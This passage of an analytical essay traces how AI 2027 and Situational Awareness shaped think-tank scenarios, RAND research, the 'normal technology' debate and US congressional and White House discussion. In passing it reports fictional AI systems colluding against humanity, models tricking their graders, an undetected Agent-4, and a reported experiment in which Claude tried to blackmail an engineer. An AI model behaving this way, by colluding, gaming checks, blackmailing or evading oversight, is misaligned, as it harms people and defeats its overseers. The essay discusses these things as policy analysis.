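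Abraham and her co-authors call the model "mathematically neutral". The algebra is neutral, but the result depends on how much a lead is worth and how dangerous haste is, which people were already arguing about. The model also assumes that both countries have the same information and payoffs, and that speed always adds risk. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a bleaker result with a game in which the players can also sabotage each other. They do so even though cooperation would give both players the highest economic growth.

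Abraham and colleagues list neither Situational Awareness nor AI 2027 among their references. Kokotajlo appears there only as one of many co-authors of a 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks.

### The donors

Donors who worry about AI risk pay for part of this research. The Perry World House volume lists eight who made or recommended gifts to RAND's AGI work: DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, Founders Pledge, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, Good Ventures, Longview, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Open Philanthropy has long been one of the largest funders of AI safety research, the field in which Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both worked. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose head called an AGI race a suicide race.

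Critics object that some of the same people fund both the community that expects AGI soon and the experts who advise the government about it. This complaint predates both Situational Awareness and AI 2027. In December 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity.

The web page of RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which grew out of the initiative, states that donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". RAND also publishes the donors' names and says that it trains staff, screens projects and requires disclosure to avoid conflicts of interest.

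The Perry World House volume suggests that donors did not dictate RAND's findings. It includes a forecast of 15 to 30 years, a case for moving faster and Fearon's argument that the military stakes are smaller than many people think, so it did little for any donor who wanted to spread alarm about 2027. But money can also influence which subjects an institute takes up, and without these gifts RAND might have spent less time on AGI. The game-theory report assumes that haste endangers everyone. Its donors probably share that assumption, so readers have reason to examine it closely.

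AGI has become a routine subject at RAND, which has run hundreds of crisis exercises on it, including 26 on economic disruption that Sytsma (2026) analyzes in *Infinite Potential*.

### Riding out the transition

In April 2026 Mueller and his colleague David Frelinger proposed a strategy based on the sceptical side of this work. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Aschenbrenner expects such an advantage, though the paper's summary does not mention him.

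The name comes from nuclear planning, in which a force "rides out" an attack if enough of it survives to retaliate. Once both superpowers had such forces, neither had much to gain by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller want something similar for AI. The United States would make its chips, data centres and power supplies harder to cripple, and develop defences against new weapons an enemy might design with AI. China would then have less reason to attack American AI, and the United States would have less reason to panic if China pulled ahead. They say this is not a plan for winning the race or slowing it down.

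The strategy has the advantage of not needing a forecast, since spare power supplies and better cyber defences are useful whether AGI arrives in 2027, in 2045 or never, and whoever builds it. Aschenbrenner's government project would be an enormous waste if AGI were decades away. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a related case to people who do want to win, arguing that resilience belongs at the core of a competitive AI strategy.

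Resilience will be hard to fund because most of the American AI industry is in private hands, and Mueller had warned the year before that companies may refuse to give up efficiency for protection they do not think they need. The strategy also depends on how large an advantage AGI brings. A country that comes second can recover and adapt if Fearon is right, but if Aschenbrenner is right that a few months could decide everything, stronger data centres and defences would give it a little more time and perhaps no other benefit.

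## April to November 2025: policy organizations divide over AI 2027

The Center for AI Policy endorsed AI 2027 on April 3, 2025, the day it appeared. Later that month, "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by two Princeton computer scientists, predicted that AI would change the world about as gradually as electricity did. Journalists and academics soon treated the two as opposing sides of the debate, while researchers in Brussels and Ottawa asked how governments should act without knowing how fast AI would advance.

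### An endorsement on the first day

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called AI 2027 "a timeline we need to take seriously" in *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025) and wanted everyone from policymakers to the general public to absorb it. The group also accepted one of the scenario's most contested claims, that a small advantage can grow into an insurmountable lead within months once AI automates research.

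The group adopted AI 2027 as a vivid new argument for measures it already supported. It had recently asked the Trump administration, which was preparing its AI Action Plan, to conduct national security audits of the most advanced AI systems, collect data on cyber incidents from AI companies and speed up research into how models reach their answers. The group also wrote that the United States must act now "whether superintelligent AI systems emerge in one year or ten", so its requests did not depend on the scenario's 2027 date.

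The requests are also modest given the danger. An audit might have exposed Agent-4 before the leak did, but the group does not say what officials should do with a model that fails an audit, even though the outcome of AI 2027 depends on that decision.

The Center for AI Policy's endorsement is poor evidence that AI 2027 persuaded outsiders, because Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, had founded the center. The article describes the authors as a team of experts that includes a former OpenAI researcher, and does not mention Larsen.

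### Five futures from Brussels

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, began writing its own AI scenarios in August 2024 and published them in July 2025 as *The future of AI*. Each of the five scenarios has two endings. Progress runs into technical limits in Plateau, and a few companies dominate in Big AI. The other three are Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. The centre wanted policymakers to test their plans against all five.

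Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 outside experts who commented on the Centre for Future Generations' drafts. In its account of its method, the Centre also names Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario as a model and says it asked the AI 2027 project for informal feedback. It used the project's estimates of available computing power as an upper limit for its own. This influence is well documented, though much of it came through personal contact before AI 2027 was published.

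The centre assumed that the largest training runs would at first grow 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, compared with 3.4-fold for the leading company in AI 2027. At constant rates, they would grow about 16-fold, 43-fold and 39-fold respectively over three years. Even in Plateau, developers use well over 10^27 operations for their largest models by mid-2026, the same order of magnitude as Agent-1, but the models still run short of good data and learn to trick the software that grades them. The two projects could therefore agree on how many chips a company would have and still disagree about what it would achieve with them.

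To choose its scenarios, the centre listed 25 factors and kept nine, including automated AI research, a narrow American lead over China and a binding international agreement. It treated each as true or false, which gives 2^9 = 512 combinations, then threw out those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It ruled out, for example, a US-China arms race without automated AI research, and powerful open models that nobody misuses on a large scale. Each rule removes a quarter of the combinations, so together they leave 512 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 288. The researchers grouped the remaining combinations and revised the groups after the experts commented.

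Some of these choices are debatable. The centre considered an arms race unrealistic until AI speeds up its own development, but governments can race because of what they expect, as Mueller argues in his paper for RAND. The US-China commission proposed a crash programme in 2024, when no AI could do a researcher's job. The centre thought harmless open models were plausible but excluded them because they were less useful for planning, so the number of scenarios in which something happens doesn't indicate how likely it is.

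### One scenario or several

AI 2027 has two endings, but both assume the same AI progress up to October 2027. The scenario can therefore help officials consider what to do if AI advances that quickly, but not whether the same policy would be a mistake if it doesn't.

Subsidies for open models, whose weights anyone can download, would look wise in the first ending of Plateau and reckless in the second. The endings share a history until 2027, in which Europe invests in open models. Then a fictional company, FrontierAI, carries out a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In the first ending, the run disappoints and AI stocks collapse, but open models keep AI cheap and widely available. In the second, the run succeeds, and a rival publishes the weights of a similar model four months later. By December 2027 a research collective has removed that model's safeguards,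 and criminals use the result to attack retailers, logistics networks and city governments.

Suppose an official has to choose one of three policies and rates the result of each from −10 to 10. The ratings are invented. "Regret" is the gap between a policy's result and the best result available in the same future.

| Policy | AI levels off | Criminals exploit open models | AI takes off | Largest regret |
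|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidize open models | 8 | −6 | −8 | 14 |
| Put the laboratories under state control | −8 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Strengthen cyber defences | 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

An official who considers only the take-off would choose state control. Cyber defence is the safest choice across all three futures, because it never scores more than six points below the best option.

But the centre decided not to give its scenarios probabilities, which officials need for some decisions. If AI can only level off or take off, state control does better than cyber defence on average only when the chance of a take-off is above 10/13, or about 77%. Officials can use scenarios without probabilities to find measures that work tolerably well in all of them, but they need a forecast like the one behind AI 2027 to decide when to risk an expensive measure that suits only one.

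A single detailed story is also better at showing how one decision limits the next. In AI 2027, the theft of a model in February makes a pause much harder in October. The centre drafted its scenarios year by year, which leaves less room for such chains of events. But because there are several scenarios, one wrong guess doesn't spoil the whole set. In Plateau, progress has largely stalled by late 2026, whereas in reality an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture that November. Readers can still use the other four scenarios.

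### Canada's security scenarios

Canadian officials had started a similar exercise a week before AI 2027 came out. On March 26, 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) includes the background paper and a summary of the discussion.

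The workshop can't have drawn on the published AI 2027, although Cass-Beggs and da Mota were in the Brussels expert group with Kokotajlo and Lifland and may have known their thinking. The 2026 report cites AI 2027 and Situational Awareness only as background, and its argument doesn't depend on either. A note lists AI 2027 with six other scenario studies, including one from the Centre for Future Generations. Another passage cites Aschenbrenner and a paper on soft nationalization on the possibility that governments will take over or merge the leading AI companies.

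Cass-Beggs and da Mota combine five speeds of AI progress, two degrees of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers into 30 possible futures for 2030, and examine five in detail. They favoured extreme cases that governments tend to neglect, so three of the five include superintelligence. They doubt that people could control a superintelligence developed so soon, but they include two scenarios in which people do, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

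In one of these, the United States and China each control a superintelligence, and the machines might help keep the peace by advising their governments that both would lose from a war. In the race ending of AI 2027, the American and Chinese systems also reach an agreement, but they serve their own aims and people die as a result. Peace between the two countries is good or catastrophic for humanity depending on whether anyone controls the machines.

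Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan. They call measures that help in most futures "no regrets" policies, and measures that matter mainly in one future "necessary bets". Governments usually carry out the first kind and keep the second in reserve, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota want both as soon as possible, since there may be no time to start later. They consider the cost of acting now "relatively modest".

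That is easier to believe of emergency plans than of some of the other bets, which conflict with each other. If AI stalls, they recommend removing regulatory obstacles to speed up business adoption. If AI comes close to human ability, they recommend international limits, if needed, on how far societies automate. A government can prepare for both futures but can't fully carry out both policies.

### AI as normal technology

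In April 2025 City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published a rebuttal of AI 2027 by Brian Chau. The same month, Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, which mostly works on free speech, published *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. This essay became the standard alternative to AI 2027, though it probably did not begin as a reply, since the two came out within weeks of each other.

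Others soon paired *AI as Normal Technology* with *AI 2027*. In June the British magazine Prospect presented the essay as an important but "much less hyped" alternative to prophets like Kokotajlo. *Understanding AI as a social technology*, based on a lecture to Italian political scientists, notes that the columnist Ezra Klein used the two papers to represent different positions. The essay also reached officials. Narayanan explains its argument stage by stage in slides of the same title on the World Bank's website. A legal scholar who reviewed the essay for Jotwell thought its title could become a "bumper-sticker-worthy catchphrase" for policy wonks. Kokotajlo also reached a policy audience, appearing more than once on the podcast of Lawfare, which had published Kannegieter's rebuttal of Aschenbrenner.

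Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new AI ability has to pass through several stages before it changes society, and that each stage has its own speed limit. They do not think that AI is trivial or that its progress will soon stop.

| Stage | What happens | Example from Narayanan's slides | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and models | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
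| Innovation | Companies turn models into products | An AI code editor | A capable model is not yet a reliable product |
| Early adoption | People start to use the products | Individuals build simple apps | Users need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Firms, norms and laws change to suit the technology | Extreme personalization | Institutions have to agree on reforms |

They use "diffusion" to mean the wider social process by which use spreads. The stages also feed back into each other, because developers need to see how a product fails in use before they can improve it. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, compares Waymo's self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that took three hours to become better at chess than any human. AlphaZero could practise against itself, while Waymo had to test each stage in field trials over two decades. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra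 and Narayanan discuss how developers have to wait for data from such trials, and how the public may not want to be test subjects.

Narayanan and Kapoor support the argument with examples of slow adoption. They compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or file an insurance claim, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis had done well in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. They also cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, although it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. Both ends of that range imply that an hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it, but the gain across the economy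 was small because workers seldom used AI.

### Where the argument meets the scenario

The argument about slow diffusion is weak against the middle of AI 2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain uses its own models to build better ones between March and September 2027. It needs no customers or hospital trials for that, and the people who make each model are also the first to use it. Slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent AI from speeding up research 50-fold inside one company.

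The argument matters much more for the next part of the scenario, in which superintelligent systems quickly take over much of the work of government, design weapons and direct the construction of robot factories. These steps require machines that work outside a laboratory and institutions willing to rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor say their case for slow effects would hold even if AI methods could improve arbitrarily fast. Fearon's doubts about turning a brilliant design into a working weapon rest on a similar idea.

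They also argue against the intelligence explosion itself. They note that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades and have since relied on one design, the transformer, for most of a decade. More papers, whether written by people or AI, may not bring new ideas any faster. They also think highly general AI has to learn from the real world, which would limit how quickly a company could build it in secret.

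A reviewer in Inference Magazine thought a shortage of chips inside the laboratory was a more immediate obstacle. In March 2027, the scenario's leading company runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder and has about 5 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, for experiments, or about 25 per coder. Results from small experiments often don't hold for large models, so researchers have to repeat a test at several sizes, and some runs last weeks. The reviewer would rather run far fewer coders and use their chips for more experiments.

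If coding takes up a share f of a research project's time, and AI makes coding instant while everything else stays the same, research becomes 1 / (1 − f) times faster. The fivefold speedup that the reviewer takes from the scenario's supporting forecast would require coding to take up 80% of the time. The reviewer expected research to become between 1.2 and 3 times faster, which corresponds to a share of about 17% to 67%. The formula understates the possible speedup, because fast coders could also catch bugs early and test several ideas in one run, making better use of the same chips. The reviewer thinks that some laboratories have already made most of these savings.

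This objection challenges the scenario's dates more directly than anything in the essay. The reviewer agreed with Kokotajlo and colleagues that AI would become a very good programmer, and estimated that a superhuman coder would arrive between 2027 and 2035. They disagreed about how much such a programmer would help.

### The reply from the AI 2027 team

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, responded in the summer of 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, when the most eager ones determine how fast a technology spreads. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool while its doctors consult ChatGPT on their own phones. The paper cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79%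 in a year.

Such surveys show that people can start using a chatbot without waiting for their institutions, but they don't measure how much of their work people do with it. A lawyer who asks one question a month may count the same as one who drafts every contract with it. Narayanan and Kapoor had raised this limitation about the 40% figure for American adults.

AI 2027 has a better answer, which is that the users who matter to its story are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. The companies face few rules about how they use their own models. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, a step the scenario had placed in late 2026. But signing a contract is only early adoption in Narayanan and Kapoor's terms. An army also has to change its training, doctrine and chain of command before a new system changes how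 it fights.

The AI 2027 team points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. They conclude that present AI learns inefficiently from experience and that nothing stops later systems from learning as efficiently as people, or more so. If they are right, much of the delay in the Waymo example would disappear. Some would remain, because a regulator still needs evidence that a car is safe, however quickly it learned to drive.

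The two teams also disagree about the limits of intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that chance limits success at such tasks and that the best human teams are already close to that limit. The AI Futures Project replied that forecasters have improved greatly since the 1980s, so there is no reason to suppose they have now reached the limit. Researchers can test the prediction about elections directly, unlike most claims in this dispute.

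Their disagreement over risk matters more to officials. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI pursues harmful aims of its own, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They see no sound basis for putting a probability on it, so they would also reject calculations like the 77% threshold above. The AI 2027 team answered with the example of COVID-19. In early March 2020, some observers saw cases growing exponentially and expected a pandemic, while others thought that predicting a global disaster from an outbreak in China required too many assumptions. A government that waited for certainty lost weeks it could have used to prepare.

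The example shows that a government sometimes has to act on a rough guess, but it doesn't help determine how large the guess should be for AI. Epidemiologists in 2020 had earlier pandemics to learn from, and nobody has observed a superintelligence.

### Why the two camps talk past each other

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the reply point by point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, because they felt it mostly didn't address their arguments. They did explain that they had paid so little attention to self-improving AI because they thought the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the system, so better technical design can't remove them.

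They also defend their refusal to write dated scenarios. When the AI 2027 team asks them what 2027 will look like, they answer "pretty much like the world in 2025". They observe that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was eerily accurate about the technology but did badly on its social effects, as he has conceded. This fits their view that social effects are harder to foresee than technical ones, and it is a fair warning to anyone who uses AI 2027 to plan for politics or employment.

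Because their thesis is about effects, they say a disappointing model should not win them converts and a breakthrough should not lose them any. The mathematical proofs of 2026 therefore don't refute the thesis. But this also makes it hard to test in the short run, because almost any laboratory result is compatible with it. An official who adopted either view in 2025 would have had to wait years for clear evidence of a mistake.

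The guide also separates two claims that readers often accept or reject together: that AI will change the economy slowly, and that people can control AI with measures such as monitoring and audits, even if nobody learns to give it reliable goals. Many readers in industry accepted the economic claim, but it doesn't establish that people can control AI. A few users with a dangerous model could do great harm long before most companies had adopted it.

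Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to that problem is resilience, meaning many separate defences across society. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They therefore disagree with Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States and its allies to keep superintelligence from countries such as North Korea. But they warn that governments that neglect resilience may later be forced into such extraordinary measures.

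### Eleven points of agreement

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, brought the two camps together for a two-day workshop. Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which the others revised until they were satisfied. The magazine Asterisk published it on November 12 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen signed for AI 2027.

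They define "strong AGI" as systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until shortly before that point, with people moving to other tasks when it automates one and progress speeding up only moderately. They also agree that the world would stop being normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework would then have failed or lost its usefulness, which gives critics a clearer test than anything in the guide.

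The AI 2027 team could agree to so much partly because their forecasts had changed. The table gives the year by which each of them thought strong AGI had a 50% chance of arriving.

| | Median in April 2025 | Median in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

The shifts of two to four years were longer than the seven months that had passed, and the three authors attributed them to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. They still considered strong AGI in 2027 plausible, but a policy organization that had adopted 2027 from the scenario's title was now relying on a date earlier than all three medians.

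All five signatories expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing tests within a few years. They also thought that it might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably in 2029, and that it probably couldn't discover new science on its own by early that year. The last expectation was wrong, at least in mathematics, where the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture came only a year after Kapoor and colleagues published the statement. Both camps had underestimated what AI could soon do on problems where a computer can check the result.

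The signatories' policy recommendations have held up better because they don't depend on a date. The signatories want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and oppose letting present AI control nuclear weapons or other critical systems. The Center for AI Policy, which took the prospect of a crisis in 2027 seriously, had asked for security audits before the scenario appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected no such crisis, also supported independent audits.

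The statement doesn't call for a national AGI project, a race with China or a halt to development. The two camps still disagree about whether monitoring and other controls would be enough for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor trust these controls more, while AI 2027 predicts that they will fail as systems become superhuman, unless researchers first learn to give AI reliable goals.

The two sides agree on secrecy, and both disagree with Aschenbrenner, who wanted to move the most advanced research to a site secure against foreign spies. The signatories consider a secret intelligence explosion potentially catastrophic because outsiders could not oversee it, and they want the public to learn quickly about capabilities, safety tests and accidents. A government could publish what a model can do and still protect its weights, but it could not then hide from Beijing how close it was to superintelligence,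 as a secret project would presumably try to do.

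## 2024 to 2026: how the texts reached the White House and Congress

Vice President JD Vance is the most senior American official to say publicly that he read either text. He mentioned *AI 2027* in a New York Times podcast interview in May 2025, about seven weeks after it appeared. Ivanka Trump had recommended *Situational Awareness* on social media in September 2024, during her father's election campaign. It is harder to establish whether the texts reached other officials, because officials seldom say where an idea came from and the writers also spoke to policymakers in private.

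### How the essay travelled

According to Goldman's profile in Fortune (2025), Aschenbrenner in a sense meant his essay to be the "Long Telegram" of the AI era. George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent the original to his superiors at the State Department in 1946 to warn of the Soviet threat. Aschenbrenner had lost his job two months before he published the essay on a website, so he needed other people to bring it to the government's attention.

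Journalists were among the first to help spread Situational Awareness. Within three weeks of its publication, Axios, which has many readers in Washington, had summarized the 165-page essay in ten takeaways. Fortune reports that policymakers and national security officials passed the essay around, and that by October 2025 Aschenbrenner was holding private discussions with policymakers. But Fortune names none of these people, so we can't check what they took from the essay, or whether they read all of it or only a summary.

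Ivanka Trump was not an official when she publicly recommended Situational Awareness before the election. She had advised her father in his first term and did not take a role in his second. Her post shows that the essay had reached his family, but it does not show that he read it or that anyone acted on it. The US-China commission proposed its Manhattan Project two months after her post, but congressional leaders choose the commission's members, and no member has mentioned the post as a reason.

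### Vance and the question of a pause

The podcast's host, Douthat, had interviewed Kokotajlo a few days before Vance's interview came out. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) asked him how fast the AI revolution was happening and what superintelligence would mean for ordinary people. Vance said he had not listened to that episode but had read Kokotajlo's paper. He did not say who had recommended it.

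Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he did not know. He said that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up under the power of Chinese AI. He did not endorse a pause, a treaty or compulsory safety tests, nor did he say he expected superintelligence by 2027.

The committee in AI 2027 faces the same objection, and in the race ending, accepting it leads to extinction. Some readers on AI safety forums concluded that the scenario had failed to persuade Vance. Others thought he had taken an unusual step by not dismissing a pause, since Washington had treated new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade. Vance's speech in Paris that February gives the second view some support. He had said then that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and by May he was at least willing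 to discuss a loss of control. But Douthat had raised the subject, and "I don't know" is a safe answer for a politician in an interview.

Even so, Vance's doubt was reasonable, and the same doubt led Abraham and her colleagues at RAND to stress verification. *AI 2027* does not recommend a way for governments to check on each other, so a reader could be convinced of the danger it describes and still not know what to do about it.

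### Advice on a Senate bill

On June 12, 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. Kokotajlo said in a post reported by VentureBeat (2025) that his team had advised her office during drafting and "tentatively" endorsed the result. This is the clearest link between an author of either text and a bill in Congress, though it rests on Kokotajlo's own account.

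Under the bill, an AI developer gains immunity from civil suits over the use of its model by doctors, lawyers and other professionals if it publishes a model card and a model specification. The model card describes the training data, test results and limitations. The model specification contains the standing instructions that shape the model's behaviour. The developer must justify blacking out any trade secrets and update the documents within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered flaw. A doctor who misreads an AI-generated treatment plan is still liable.

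Kokotajlo had three reservations. A company could accept liability and keep its specification secret, it could black out too much, and 30 days could be too long in a crisis. The worry about 30 days makes most sense if AI progress may become extremely fast. In his scenario, algorithmic progress at OpenBrain runs at about 50 times its normal speed in September 2027, so 30 days would bring 1,500 days of ordinary progress, or about four years. The bill would also have little effect on a system like Agent-4, which OpenBrain uses for its own research, because a company that does not sell a model to professionals does not need protection from lawsuits over their use of it.

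Lummis gave a more ordinary reason for the bill in her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), stressing that professionals who use AI must check its output and stand behind their advice. If Kokotajlo's account is right, his team influenced the bill, but Lummis's argument for it does not depend on the scenario, on superintelligence or on any date. Congress had not passed the bill by December 1, 2025, when it was meant to take effect.

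Kokotajlo had campaigned for transparency before he published *AI 2027*. In October 2024 he and Dean Ball, a policy writer then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, published "4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development" in Time. They wanted leading companies to tell the public about major new capabilities, the principles they train models to follow and their reasons for thinking the models safe. They also wanted the companies to protect employees who report dangers. Kokotajlo had supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and Ball had opposed it, so they looked for measures that both camps could accept.

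Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in April 2025, the month AI 2027 appeared, and helped write the administration's AI Action Plan before leaving in August. He knew Kokotajlo's views firsthand and could have brought them into the White House, but his appointment does not show that the administration adopted any of them. Ball also had his own views on AI policy, and the article he wrote with Kokotajlo came out six months before AI 2027.

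### What members of Congress said

On June 25, 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. According to the committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), nobody named either text in the opening statements or in the questioning through Ritchie Torres's turn. But several speakers made similar arguments.

Torres, a New York Democrat, came closest to Aschenbrenner's view. He wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project" and thought the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. He pointed out that China had built more than 400 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had built just over 50. Congress was considering a bill that would end most tax credits for clean energy, and Torres cited the AI race as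 a reason to keep them.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the comparison to the Manhattan Project was only partly right, because private companies had created the most advanced AI. But he wanted the energy and computing power to be in the United States. He also told the committee that "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be built by late 2026 or early 2027. That is close to the date in both texts, but Anthropic's leaders had their own forecast and had used the same phrase since 2024.

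Another witness, Mark Beall, was connected to the essay through Gladstone AI, which he had co-founded. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone cited Aschenbrenner in their report on a superintelligence project that April. By June, Beall represented a different group, the AI Policy Network. Beall (2025) argued in his written testimony that America was in two races with China, one for commercial dominance and one to superintelligence. At the hearing he described the second as "humanity against time".

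Beall proposed a classified programme to test whether people could lose control of AI systems or turn them into weapons. If uncontrollable AI seemed imminent, he wanted narrow talks with China, provided the two sides could find ways to verify what they agreed. Through such talks, the government might begin to find out whether China would pause, a question Vance had raised a month before Beall's proposal.

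The members' remarks also show where some of their concerns came from. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, showed a clip from *The Matrix* and cited a press report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. He had also met Clark before the hearing. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment he had read about in Clark's newsletter, in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, telling Beall his testimony made clear that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats.

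Think tanks contributed evidence on a narrower subject, chip smuggling. Beall cited an estimate by CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced chips, worth $2 billion, into China in a year. The estimate strengthened the case for a bill that the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, had already introduced to make exported chips report their location.

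Neither title came up in these exchanges, which is weak evidence against influence. A witness with a few minutes to speak has little reason to cite a blogger's scenario or a fired employee's essay, even after learning something from it. But members do sometimes say what they have read or seen, and at this hearing they mentioned a film, news reports and company experiments.

### A meeting in the Capitol

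The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), founded in 1945 by Manhattan Project scientists, gathered about 80 people at the Capitol on September 18, 2025, to discuss AGI. They included Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu and experts from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), FAS's account of the meeting, reports scepticism about a Manhattan Project for AI. The wartime project depended on secrecy and government control, while private companies develop AI across many countries. Participants thought a state-led effort to build AGI would be infeasible and might backfire.

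They doubted that China was racing towards AGI in the way Silicon Valley supposed. Its government puts more effort into spreading AI through manufacturing, healthcare and other existing sectors than into building AGI. Several speakers thought competition between companies was driving the race more than the American or Chinese government was. They wanted officials to rehearse their response to emergencies and to set up a hub modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center, which would collect information from different agencies without directing AI development.

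Neither text appears in the FAS account of the discussion or in its policy options. FAS cites Sam Altman for the view that AGI may arrive this decade. A background paper that Oliver Stephenson of FAS wrote for participants cites a Reuters story on the US-China commission's proposal and presents *AI as Normal Technology* as the opposing view. One speaker defined AGI as "millions of programmers" limited only by computing power. This resembles the million programmers in Mitre's testimony to the Senate that March, and people from RAND attended the meeting. The participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it, so someone may have mentioned either text without leaving a record.

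Lieu was already interested in AI before the meeting. In January 2023, more than a year before Aschenbrenner's essay, he introduced a House resolution on AI that ChatGPT wrote. The meeting gave him and Foster, a physicist by training, access to specialists in the subject.

FAS returned to the subject in May 2026 with a longer study based on workshops with more than 300 people. Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) divides opinion into three camps:

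| View of AI | What its holders expect | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage | Today's AI will disappoint | Fraud, wasted investment, distracted policymakers |
| Normal technology | AI will spread gradually, as electricity did | Unreliable systems, uneven adoption, misuse by more people |
| Autonomous power | AI may become superhuman and act for itself | Concentrated power, loss of human control |

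The FAS executive summary names neither *Situational Awareness* nor *AI 2027*. It uses Narayanan and Kapoor's name for the middle camp, but describes the danger at the centre of *AI 2027* without mentioning the scenario's date, story or authors. FAS advises policymakers to ask what evidence would change their minds about any proposal and whether it would arrive in time. In *AI 2027*, such evidence barely arrives in time, because the leak about Agent-4 comes a month after Agent-4 surpasses human researchers.

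The Future of Life Institute paid for both projects. Its head, Max Tegmark, opposes an AGI race. FAS says the views in the projects are not necessarily the institute's. The scepticism about a Manhattan Project suited the institute, but other participants had their own reasons for being sceptical.

### The White House rejects rapid takeoff

David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, dismissed the central prediction of both texts. On August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

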